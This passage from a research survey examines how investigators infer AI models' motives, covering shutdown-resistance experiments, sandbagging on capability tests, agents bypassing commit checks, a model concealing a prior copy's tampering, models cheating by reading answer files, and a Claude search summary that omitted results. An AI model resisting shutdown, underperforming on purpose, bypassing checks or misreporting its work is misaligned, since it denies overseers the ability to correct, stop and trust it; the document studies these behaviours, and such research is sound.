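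*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed an injected concept about 20 percent of the time. They did best when the researchers injected it about two-thirds of the way through the network.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses Lindsey's definition of introspection, which requires more than a correct answer. The internal state must cause the report, and the model can't simply infer that state from something odd in its earlier output. The report must also come from a representation of the state itself, but researchers have only indirect evidence for this condition. The study kept the visible text the same and changed where in the text the injection occurred. It found that separate internal components affected whether the model reported an injection and which position it named.

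A model's denial can be wrong too. *Latent Introspection* found that an open model, Qwen-32B, usually denied any injection even when its internal output scores showed signs of one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment in which a prompt with accurate information about how introspection might work raised detection from 0.3 to 39.9 percent.

Critics question what the models are detecting. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that detection can be accurate but suggests that a model may be reacting to an irregularity without representing its own state. It cites Lederman and Mahowald, who found that models could tell that something was wrong but could not reliably identify what it was, and often guessed common concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that models use different circuits to detect an injection and to name it.

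Training can improve detection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites a study in which a model trained for the task detected 95.5 percent of injections with no false alarms. But the training may have created a special-purpose detector instead of revealing a general ability.

The main limitation of these experiments for failure labels is that they test whether a model can notice a change that researchers have planted. To explain why it ignored a spending limit, a model would have to identify which of its ordinary internal states caused the choice. Lindsey acknowledges that injection is an unnatural setting and that it is unclear how the results apply to normal use.

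### Using reasoning to choose a test

Even unreliable reasoning can suggest a cause that the investigator had not considered. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that developers therefore need readable reasoning as well as a tool that answers yes-or-no questions about a model, because someone still has to think of the right questions. Several investigations of suspicious behaviour have begun with a cause suggested by the model's reasoning.

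Suppose the agent that edited the archive folder had written, just before the edit, that the rule only forbade deleting files. It would then be very unlikely that the agent had missed the rule. The statement is less helpful for deciding whether the agent misunderstood the rule or chose to override it, because an agent that wanted to override the rule might write the same thing as an excuse.

The earlier priors were 0.5 that the agent missed the rule, 0.3 that it overrode the rule and 0.2 that it thought the rule did not apply. Suppose the chances of the agent writing that sentence in each case are 0, 0.2 and 0.6. The products are 0, 0.06 and 0.12, which normalize to posteriors of 0, 0.33 and 0.67. The agent's own explanation is now the most probable, but there is still a one-in-three chance that the agent overrode the rule and wrote the sentence as an excuse.

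Rewording the rule is a better way to tell a misunderstanding from an excuse than repeating it word for word. The developer can replace "leave the folder alone" with "do not edit, move or delete anything in the folder" and replay the run several times. If the edits stop, the agent had probably misunderstood the original wording. If they continue and the agent gives a new justification each time, it was more likely making an excuse.

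## Shutdown resistance: self-preservation or conflicting instructions

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, reported that some models interfered with a mechanism for shutting them down. "Self-preservation" is an obvious label for this behavior. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that a clearer prompt ended the interference, and suggested that the models had been unsure which of two instructions took priority. Much of the debate since then has been about what that result can prove.

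### The experiment

In Palisade's experiment, an agent works through a few easy maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, the agent is warned that its next request will shut down the computer it is running on. It can make the request and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on. Palisade counts a run as resistance only if the interference succeeds.

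*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials of this kind on thirteen models. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs when the prompt did not ask them to allow it. When the user's message did ask, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. The philosopher David Thorstad reviews these figures sceptically in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026).

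Clarifying in the prompt that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task made little difference to Grok 4, which still resisted in 67 percent of runs. The rate dropped to 2 percent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Thorstad argues that the problem lies largely with this one model, and that most results from the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

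Models also obeyed the instruction not to interfere with shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message. This is surprising because OpenAI trains its models to put developers' instructions, which normally go in the system prompt, ahead of users' instructions. Schlatter and colleagues found resistance in up to 97 percent of runs despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. That figure is well above Grok 4's 72 percent, so it probably comes from runs that put the instruction in the system prompt.

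### DeepMind's reanalysis

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda studied an early version of the experiment. They first read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. When the model had been warned about the shutdown but didn't comply, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or at least save its progress. They then changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

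| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace Gemini after its deletion | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda's 7 percent counts only runs in which Gemini immediately requested the next problem. They counted anything else as non-compliance, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, so the other 93 percent of runs did not necessarily involve resistance. By Palisade's measure, Gemini had complied in every early test that included an instruction to allow shutdown.

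The version that raised compliance from 84 to 100 percent also put shutdown first and told Gemini to keep requesting problems. The researchers added that last instruction because Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently treating this as compliance. Some of the 16 percent that did not comply may therefore have been failed attempts to obey.

Gemini's reasoning also suggests a third explanation, that the model may have seen the shutdown as a puzzle to solve. This is a different mistake from not knowing which instruction comes first. An AI judge found that the model wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33 percent of the non-compliant runs without a warning and 89 percent of those with one. As a share of all runs, non-compliant runs with this suspicion fell from about 31 to 14 percent when the warning was added, while those without it fell from about 62 to 2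 percent. If the written reasoning is a fair guide, the warning removed nearly all non-compliance except in runs where the model had this suspicion.

The clarified prompts also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs of each version. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes a small independent replication, in which o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with one of Palisade's prompts and in none of 100 with prompts modelled on DeepMind's.

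Observing no resistance does not rule out rare resistance. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives an upper limit for p of about 0.3 percent after 1,000 runs, 0.6 percent after 500 and 3 percent after 100. These limits apply only to the prompts tested. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well in their environment than their own prompts did.

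### What a clearer prompt can prove

Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) generalise the inference in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, a guide that Rajamanoharan and Nanda advised on. If clarifying the task's priorities ends a behaviour, they write, ambiguous instructions probably caused it. They apply this rule to Palisade's experiment and conclude that the resistance came from unclear instructions, not self-preservation.

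The rule overlooks other explanations that make the same prediction. A model might be strongly inclined to finish its task, or even to keep running, but more strongly inclined to follow an explicit order. The last three versions of DeepMind's experiment can't tell these possibilities apart:

| Explanation | Shutdown takes precedence | Deletion and replacement as well | Shutdown after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
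| The model is unsure which instruction comes first | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| It is inclined to finish the task, but explicit orders outweigh this | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| It is inclined to keep running, but explicit orders outweigh this | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| It is inclined to keep running, and this outweighs explicit orders | Resists | Resists | Resists |

Full compliance is strong evidence against the last explanation, at least in this setting. Rajamanoharan and Nanda say their results don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, and that the experiment is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

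A critic who commented on their post argued for the second explanation. On this view, the model's reasoning takes into account that avoiding shutdown would help it reach its goal, but a direct order outweighs this. Developers can therefore stop each unwanted action by forbidding it, but the reasoning that produced the action remains and could lead to others that nobody thought to forbid.

In reply, Nanda distinguished two kinds of instrumental reasoning, meaning reasoning about what would help achieve a goal. In the narrow kind, the model resists shutdown because it would stop the model from finishing its current task. In the general kind, the model resists because training has made it inclined to preserve itself, whatever its task. He thinks narrow reasoning and instruction-following explain all of the results, so the experiment is no evidence for the general kind.

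The critic answered that a model doesn't need a lasting drive to be dangerous, because it could conclude in each new task that staying on would help. Nanda thinks the source of the goal matters a great deal. If the goal comes from the prompt, a developer can add a rule that shutdown always comes first. That rule may not override a goal the model carries from one task to the next.

Some of Palisade's results help to separate the first two explanations. Grok 4 resisted shutdown 67 percent of the time even when its instructions covered what to do if shutdown and the task conflicted. Those instructions should have largely removed uncertainty about priority, but resistance dropped sharply only with the more forceful instruction. That fits an inclination to finish the task better than ambiguity, unless Grok 4 also took the shutdown for a puzzle. For GPT-5 and o3, a simple request nearly eliminated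 resistance, so ambiguity remains plausible.

Another test is to make finishing the task unnecessary without ordering the model to put shutdown first. Nanda has described telling the model that another model would complete the work, which also ended the resistance. This result suggests that the unfinished task was an important cause of the resistance, and it is hard to explain if self-preservation was the main cause.

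*Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025), Palisade's earlier account by the same three researchers, includes a result that suggests self-preservation instead. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again after the shutdown, resistance rose substantially in every model they tested. The researchers did not treat this as proof of a survival motive, because the message was unrealistic and the models may have taken the situation for fiction.

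A reader of *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* suspected that the models behave as if an automatic grader will score them, as in much of their training. The reader rewrote the task so that only a shutdown would earn points after the warning arrived. Resistance fell to 0 in 100 runs for o3 and o4-mini, and to 1 in 100 for codex-mini. When the prompt included a line like Palisade's about never running again, resistance was still at most 2 in 100. This is evidence against a strong survival motive, but the new prompt also cleared up confusing instructions about how to submit answers, so we can't tell whether the models had resisted to earn points or because the instructions were ambiguous.

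### What the two groups agree on

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, says his group never claimed the models had an overall survival motive. The 2025 account mostly supports him. In it, the group raised a survival drive as a hypothesis and said the results were hard to interpret, though it also said models might show "survival-oriented behavior" in some circumstances. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, Ladish attributed the resistance to a strong drive to complete tasks.

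Both groups accept that the models interfered with shutdown, that wording has a large effect, and that the unfinished task explains much of the behaviour. Neither thinks the experiment is good evidence of a general wish to survive. They also agree that the behaviour matters for safety, because developers can't foresee every conflict between instructions.

They still differ over how much ambiguity explains. Palisade notes that some models resisted even after being told explicitly which instruction took priority, and that moving the shutdown instruction to the system prompt made resistance more common. One of its researchers adds that harder maths problems made almost no difference, although Gemini had mentioned the easy problems as a reason to suspect a puzzle. "Instruction ambiguity" doesn't readily explain these findings. A drive to finish tasks doesn't explain the effect of the system prompt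 either, and Palisade says it doesn't know the cause.

### Later experiments on ambiguity and unfinished work

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied several of the suspected causes separately. They gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. The shortcut involved interfering with shutdown controls in some tasks and something else, such as taking another team's budget, in others. Each version had 210 runs.

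In the basic version, which forbade the shortcut but left the official procedure open, models took the shortcut in 4 runs. Vague rules raised the rate by 4.8 percentage points, to about 14 runs. Blocking the official procedure raised it much more, to 37 runs, even though the rules still forbade the shortcut. Describing the task as critical made no difference, and adding existential stakes lowered the rate by half a percentage point.

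This is stronger evidence that task completion matters than a single clarified prompt, because the rules stayed the same while the need for the shortcut changed. It is weaker evidence about self-preservation, since most of the shortcuts had nothing to do with the model's own shutdown. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of all the shortcuts, so the averages may not describe the other models well.

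Current models can also continue because they doubt who sent the request to stop, a reason that Palisade's experiment did not test. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues inserted requests to stop into recorded agent runs and gave the agents a way to check the sender's signature. They also ran a version without the check, and another in which they hid a false request in a file or database result that the agent read. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of computing tasks.

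| Model | Did not comply, check available | Did not comply, no check | Obeyed a hidden false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

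Fable 5 ignored 23 percent of the unsigned requests to stop but complied with every request when it could check the signature. Labeling the first result "shutdown resistance" would obscure the fact that an agent should ignore some requests to stop. But doubt about the sender may not explain the whole difference, because the version with the signature check also told agents whom to trust and how to respond.

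Doubt about whether a shutdown request is genuine can't explain every case of resistance. In recorded sessions with real software developers, 1.4 percent of responses did not comply, and 61 percent of these came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one test, Kimi verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. Across all the datasets, agents were least likely to continue when told that the team had cancelled the task, which fits the idea that they continue because their work is unfinished.

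Biyani and colleagues also used an AI model to label the reasons agents gave, but they say these labels do not establish the underlying motivation. Even the outcome can be misleading. In 18.5 percent of the labelled non-compliant responses from the developer sessions, the agent agreed to stop without asking for a delay but chose the command for postponing. An annotator might count these responses as resistance, but the agent probably used the controls incorrectly.

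### Evidence from inside the models

Neither side in the original dispute reports measuring activations. Rajamanoharan and Nanda work on interpretability, but their evidence came from Gemini's written reasoning and from changes to the prompt and task. Palisade Research could not examine the internals of o3, GPT-5 or Grok 4 because the developers do not publish the weights. In its December 2025 fundraising post, *Help keep AI under human control*, Palisade said that behaviour was becoming a less reliable sign of motives. It was also working with open-weight models, on which it could use steering.

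Steering a model to accept shutdown would not by itself show why it had resisted. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) tries to make a small model choose "STOP" over "KEEP" more often in artificial shutdown scenarios, without changing its other answers. The paper does not treat "KEEP" as evidence of a self-preservation motive. If the steering worked, it could have weakened a wish to continue, strengthened obedience or only made the word "STOP" more likely.

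Researchers could test the ambiguity explanation by training a probe on unrelated tasks to detect which of two conflicting instructions a model represents as having priority. They could then apply the probe just before the model resists shutdown. If it showed that the model gave priority to the shutdown instruction, uncertainty about priority would be a less likely cause. If it showed that the model gave priority to the task, the model probably misjudged which instruction came first.

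## Shortcuts, deliberate underperformance and whistleblowing: testing motives by changing the situation

Clearer prompts ended most of the shutdown resistance, but that result was consistent with several motives. Model forensics is meant to narrow them down by testing each one separately and in more than one way. *Model Incrimination* (2026), titled after the method's original name, applies the method to six simulated settings in which AI agents do something that looks bad.

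The investigator first reads the model's chain of thought in many runs to find possible explanations. The investigator then works out what each explanation predicts, changes the prompt or the simulated environment, and reruns the agent to see which predictions hold. Because nobody knows the true motive, the paper's standard of evidence is agreement among independent tests.

The main question is whether the model knowingly went against the user's intent, which is misalignment, or caused harm without realising it, which is a mistake. Suppose a coding agent deletes the software that monitors it. If it was only trying to make a program run faster, a filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them should be enough to prevent the harm. If it wanted to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around the filter.

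### Warnings in an investor email

In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, a draft email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar, and told it to make the pitch as compelling as possible. One of the company's files, a legal review, showed that the main client used the product for surveillance of ethnic minorities. Kimi added a warning to the email in 65 percent of runs. It never added one when the researchers replaced the surveillance content with something unremarkable.

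Kimi's reasoning referred to ethics, the law, possible harm to the investors and the company, and the email being sent automatically with little human checking. The researchers changed these factors one at a time, then several together.

| Change to the situation | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The client tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| The prompt does not mention the automated process | 51% |
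| The investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| The legal review describes the operations as lawful | 56% |
| A warning would probably put the company out of business | 57% |
| Several factors removed together | about 3% |

Removing the ethical problem had more than twice the effect of any other single change in the table. Protecting the company was at most a minor motive, since Kimi usually warned the investors even when doing so would probably ruin it.

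However, the ethical edit may also have lowered the risk to investors, because a company that tracks vehicles exposes them to less legal trouble and bad publicity than one that helps persecute minorities. Part of the 30-point drop could therefore be Kimi's response to that lower risk.

Testing one factor at a time can also miss a real cause. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the warning rate only from 65 to 59 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers removed most of the other reasons for a warning, the same change lowered it from 19 to 3 percent.

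A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose each reason is enough to trigger a warning with some probability q, independently of the others:

warning rate = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

If the other reasons already produce warnings in 59 percent of runs, adding a reason with a q of 0.15 raises the rate to 65 percent. If they produce warnings in only 3 percent of runs, adding a reason with a q of 0.16 raises it to 19 percent. The country could therefore have had nearly the same influence in both cases, but in the original prompt Kimi usually had another reason to warn the investors. A third comparison fits less well, because the rate fell from 18 to 13 percent, which implies a q of about 0.06.

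Singh and colleagues also varied the email's recipient while keeping the surveillance the same. Kimi included a warning in 88 percent of emails to the company's board and 56 percent to a possible buyer, but in only 29 percent to a reporter, 23 percent to a regulator and 11 percent to landlords. The researchers concluded that Kimi was mainly protecting people with a financial stake, because a general motive to expose the abuse should have produced more warnings to reporters and regulators.

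This reading is reasonable, but changing the recipient also changes the email's purpose. Someone who strongly objected to the surveillance might still think an email to a landlord was the wrong place to raise it.

Kimi's stated reasons gave a different ranking of its motives from the experiments, and that ranking depended on the form of the question. When the researchers required a justification for each change to the email, Kimi cited investor protection in all the runs with a warning, legal compliance in 97 percent and ethics in 84 percent. An annotator who counted these reasons would have put ethics third, although removing the ethical problem had the largest effect. When the researchers instead asked Kimi to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first.

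### A shortcut around tedious work

*Model Incrimination* describes another case, involving a related model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The researchers asked it to set up an automatic check for type errors (mistakes such as using text where the program expects a number) in a software library. The check would run whenever someone committed a change, or saved it to the project's history. Kimi then had to commit a file, but the new check blocked it because the library already contained many type errors.

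In 13 percent of runs, Kimi broke its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work. The obvious label is laziness, but Kimi might have thought it wasn't supposed to fix the old errors.

These explanations make different predictions. If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors to fix. The researchers reduced the number of errors, and the rate of shortcuts fell smoothly. If Kimi had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes say that the errors didn't need fixing when asked about another agent in the same situation. It never did. The paper concludes that Kimi has a real disposition to choose actions that take less effort.

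A judgement about the scope of the job could also explain the result with fewer errors. A programmer might fix three old errors but regard three hundred as a separate project. The third-person answers count against this explanation, but they don't establish what Kimi thought during the run.

The same model's behaviour in a guessing game shows why. Singh and colleagues had it look for a secret number, and in 76.8 percent of runs it cheated by reading the number from a file. When they asked it directly afterwards, it called this a legitimate solution about 80 percent of the time, but it never did so when they asked about the same conduct in the third person. Kimi can evidently identify an action as wrong when asked about it in the third person, yet defend it when asked about its own conduct. It may have done the same with the type errors.

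Even if Kimi chose the shortcut deliberately, it may not have realised that the user would object. The researchers looked for signs of concealment, assuming that a model that knew it was doing something wrong would try to hide it. They let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, from a narrow review that would miss the shortcut to a broad one that would catch it. Kimi did not choose the narrow review more often after taking the shortcut than after fixing all the errors.

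This is weak evidence that Kimi didn't know. It may have suspected a test, or failed to understand that the narrow review would hide the shortcut. Or it may have been willing to skip work but not to cover up having done so.

Suppose the prior probability that Kimi knew the user would object is 0.5, and assume it would conceal the shortcut only if it knew. If a model that knew would try to conceal the shortcut 90 percent of the time, finding no concealment lowers the probability to 0.09. If it would do so only 20 percent of the time, the probability falls only to 0.44. Nobody has measured how often a model in this position conceals a shortcut, so finding no concealment can't establish with confidence whether Kimi knew. *Model Incrimination* acknowledges that such problems limit confidence in its conclusions.

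### Deliberately failing a test

Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. In one version of a well-known experiment, a model takes an arithmetic test that determines whether developers can deploy it. It finds a document with a rule that a score above 50 percent will prevent deployment and lead to "unlearning", training that removes its knowledge of arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 scored 50 percent or less in about 60 percent of runs. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a low score had these consequences, R1 scored that low in only about 1 percent of runs. R1 could clearly do the arithmetic, and "self-preservation" seems a natural label.

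R1's reasoning suggested another explanation. It often quoted the prompt's statement that the developers wanted to find out whether they could deploy the model, combined this with the 50 percent rule, and concluded that the developers wanted a low score.

*How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* describes two attempts to remove this confusion without ordering the model to do its best. Both deleted the statement about deployment and made the document longer. The first also marked the rule as meant for developers and said models should ignore it. The second moved the rule to a list of past changes, with a note that the policy still applied but that models weren't supposed to see it during the test. R1's sandbagging rate fell to 6.5 percent with the first and 4.2 percent with the second.

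This is good evidence that confusion caused most of R1's low scores. It is less conclusive about self-preservation, because both versions also included a hint that the rule shouldn't influence the model. A model with a mild preference for being deployed might follow that hint, just as a model motivated to finish its task might still obey a clear order to shut down.

Singh and colleagues also tried the changes on OpenAI's o3, whose sandbagging rate fell from 31.6 percent to zero. They originally wrote that confusion explained nearly all the sandbagging in both models. A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 disputed this and produced further results from that study, with 200 runs per condition.

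In those results, o3 still lost about 10 points of accuracy in two prompt versions that didn't mention deployment, when a high score had the original consequences. It showed no significant loss in any of seven prompt versions when the consequence was unrelated to deployment or unlearning, such as losing points or updating a spreadsheet.

If o3 had simply taken any threshold as an instruction to stay below it, it should also have underperformed in the version that involved losing points. Its behaviour apparently depended on what would happen to the model. This doesn't establish that o3 wished to survive, because it may have assumed that the developers wanted a model they could deploy.

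One of the investigators accepted that the new data resolved his objection to the earlier study. He called the original concluding sentence an oversight and said the team had not investigated o3 rigorously. He and the critic ended up fairly close on o3, since the critic claimed only that some of its sandbagging came from a wish to be deployed, and the investigator thought this plausible.

They disagreed more about the method. The critic argued that some combination of changes will make almost any misbehaviour disappear, so investigators can always find a reason to call a model confused. He added that models are good at persuading themselves that the user wanted what they did. The investigator replied that his team had designed both changes to remove one specific confusion in R1 and had then applied them unchanged to o3.

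That reply answers the suspicion that the team had searched for a convenient result. But the changes did not reveal a motive that other tests of o3 supported, so an investigation relying on the changes alone would have cleared the model too soon.

In a different experiment with R1, the tests agreed with each other. R1 took a maths test and found a note, apparently from an earlier copy of itself, saying that the copy had secretly made the questions easy to keep the model from being used in autonomous weapons. When asked afterwards whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 said no in 46.9 percent of runs.

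Its reasoning often included the argument that it was the same model as the copy and should act consistently with it. Three results support this explanation:

- When the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead, R1 concealed the tampering in only 7.4 percent of runs. Other models' rates fell by at most half.
- R1 expressed doubts about the note about as often in both versions (12.2 and 16.6 percent), so greater trust in its own copy is an unlikely explanation.
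- When the researchers kept regenerating sentences about the earlier copy until they disappeared from the reasoning, the rate of concealment fell to 33 percent.

The evidence comes from different methods, which makes it stronger than evidence from another rewording of the prompt. The explanation is still incomplete, because R1 concealed the tampering in a third of runs even without those sentences. R1 also rarely concealed tampering that the copy had done for fun, so its behaviour depended on the reason for the tampering as well as the source.

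### Tasks that look like puzzles

A model may also misbehave because it doesn't take the situation seriously. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who reanalysed the shutdown experiment, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treats an evaluation as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences in which it should play along. Lindner and colleagues found cases in which Gemini models recognised that a test was designed to detect a particular harmful action and then deliberately took that action.

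Here the model's suspicion that it is being tested makes the results look worse, whereas researchers usually worry that such suspicion will make a model behave better and the results look too good. An annotator who labelled the action "deception" or "power-seeking" would be describing a role that the model thought it was supposed to play.

The guessing game is one setting that encourages this reading. The model had up to 15 attempts to find a number between 1 and 1,024. After each wrong guess, a program told it whether to go higher or lower, but this advice was correct only 70 percent of the time. The program's code also revealed the location of the file containing the number. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* points out that no sensible test would expose its answer like this, so a model could think the file was part of the puzzle.

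The arithmetic supports that suspicion. The information in one piece of advice that is correct with probability p is at most

1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits

With p = 0.7, each piece of advice provides at most about 0.12 bits, so 15 pieces provide at most about 1.8 bits. Identifying one number out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. A model that followed the rules would therefore nearly always fail, and one that noticed this might reasonably conclude that the designers had intended another solution.

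When the advice was always correct, Kimi K2 Thinking could easily find the number by halving the range each time, and it cheated in only 8.1 percent of runs. This is consistent with the model cheating when honest work is hopeless, but also with it looking for the intended trick.

The model forensics researchers found a more revealing change for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often cheated at puzzles even when the prompt discouraged it. Most of the cheating stopped when it played against a human. Gemini may have regarded cheating as harmless when nobody else was involved. But a human opponent also turns the task into a contest with familiar rules, and the model may be more cautious because someone is watching.

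The puzzle explanation is reassuring in that it suggests Gemini has no stable motive to cause harm, but a model that mistakes a real task for a game could still do damage.

### When an edit changes too much

The main weakness of this method is that changing the prompt may alter more than the intended factor. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* recommends removing ambiguity and hints before the investigation starts, but edits made to test a motive can introduce new ambiguity or hints.

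In a variation on the investor email, the company's drones monitored people whom the government planned to move for a building project. Singh and colleagues tried two ways of telling Kimi that this was legal. A legal assessment that cited particular laws lowered the warning rate from 62 to 46 percent, while a general statement that everything was lawful lowered it to 33 percent. They intended both edits to change the same belief and couldn't explain the difference. If they had tried only one, their estimate of how much legality affected Kimi's warnings would have depended on which one they chose.

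In another case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would improve an older model's maths, and it often copied the answers to the practice questions into the prompt. It stopped when it had to write down after each turn whether it risked doing this. The investigators took this as a sign that the copying came from poor judgement rather than deliberate cheating. But the new requirement also signalled that someone cared about the problem and might read Kimi's answer, which could also have deterred a deliberate cheat.

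One safeguard is to check whether the edit changed the model's reasoning as intended. After the researchers replaced people with vehicles in the investor email, human rights disappeared from Kimi's justifications, and mentions of ethics fell from 84 to 26 percent. This shows that the edit worked, but it may also have had other effects that the check didn't detect.

Another safeguard is to make the same change in several ways. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, software that does this automatically. It collects 30 responses to each of many prompts and looks for unexpected behaviour. An AI investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour recurs.

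In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a piece of code containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. An annotator might have labelled this an arithmetic error. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The names "upper" and "lower" also led to the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Because both neutral pairs suppressed the error, the misleading names are a much more likely cause than an accidental feature of one edit.

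Even so, Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effect of each edit, because many of CHIVE's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. When they built a test from these results, they used AI judges to remove edits that changed several things at once.

The test was to predict, from a transcript, whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. The predictor did no better when given any of three tools that read the model's activations. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. One tool indicated this link in only 0.6 percent of the cases in which the edit did change the behaviour.

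CHIVE mostly finds simple behaviours, such as coding mistakes, for which a clean edit exists. Motives are harder to isolate. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, the claim that a model considered an action legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have taken it otherwise. Testing this requires changing the model's view of the action and nothing else, which is often difficult.

### How much evidence a motive needs

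Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research describing AI failures in terms of human-like motives often needs stronger evidence for its conclusions. They don't object to the terms themselves, and they hold that a claim about how a model behaves needs less support than a claim about the internal mechanism responsible.

In their view, a study can't establish that a model has a goal of its own unless it also tests simpler explanations, such as role-play or a habit of finishing the task. They think the shutdown experiments are among the studies that haven't yet tested such explanations enough.

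Gupta and colleagues also show that labels can depend on how responses are scored. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave more widely. When they scored the same responses with different AI judges and different rules for counting borderline scores, the measured rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unusual material. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, the model gave misaligned answers 5.88 percent of the time, counting only coherent responses. So some misbehaviour that researchers attribute to bad examples might result from training on anything unusual.

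Annotators can agree closely even when some of the test cases are flawed. DeceptionBench, a set of tests for deception, reports 97.1 percent agreement with human judgements, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18 percent of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to decide whether the model had been deceptive.

Their criticism targets alarming conclusions, but harmless ones need the same support. Saying that a model "was confused about what the user wanted" also attributes a human-like state of mind to it, and two edits to the prompt were not enough to establish that o3 was confused.

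## Checking diagnoses against internals in frontier models and models with planted behaviours

Changing the prompt can provide evidence against a proposed motive, but it doesn't show what the model represented when it acted. A developer with access to the weights can also examine the model's internals. Anthropic has done this for several incidents and published the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models.

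Its main tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break activations down into a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, so a name like "deception" can be wrong, just as a transcript label can.

### The false search summary

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test of an early version in which another AI model played both the user and the search engine. Claude searched for recent work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and got back invented news stories claiming that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team amid a scandal. According to Claude's instructions, the user would not see the search results. Claude ignored the stories, wrote a cheerful summary of progress in the field from its existing knowledge, and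 presented it as the result of the search.

The transcript shows that the summary was false and that Claude had the real results in front of it, but not whether Claude left them out to protect Anthropic's reputation or because it took them for a prompt injection.

The activations support the second explanation. A feature for prompt injections became active on the stories, and one for ignoring prompt injections became active before the reply and stayed active during it. But features that Anthropic had named "holding back one's true thoughts" and "fake explanations" also became active. Anthropic concluded that spotting the attack may have influenced Claude's decision to omit the stories, and that Claude internally represented the omission as concealment or deception.

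The internal evidence therefore made the label "deception" more precise but did not overturn it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the case among those with benign explanations, a more charitable reading than Anthropic's own. Claude could have recognised the attack and told the user that the results looked false.

Anthropic found the same pattern of features in several training transcripts. In one, Claude silently ignored an injected instruction to write in capital letters. This supports the prompt-injection explanation, because writing in capitals would not have harmed Anthropic's reputation.

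The researchers also had Claude continue the original transcript as if writing a document that analysed the conversation. In most of these analyses, Claude approved of the response as resistance to an attack, but in 12 of 30 it mentioned that the response could be seen as uncooperative or deceptive. This evidence comes from generated text, not activations, and it concerns Claude's judgement of the response afterwards.

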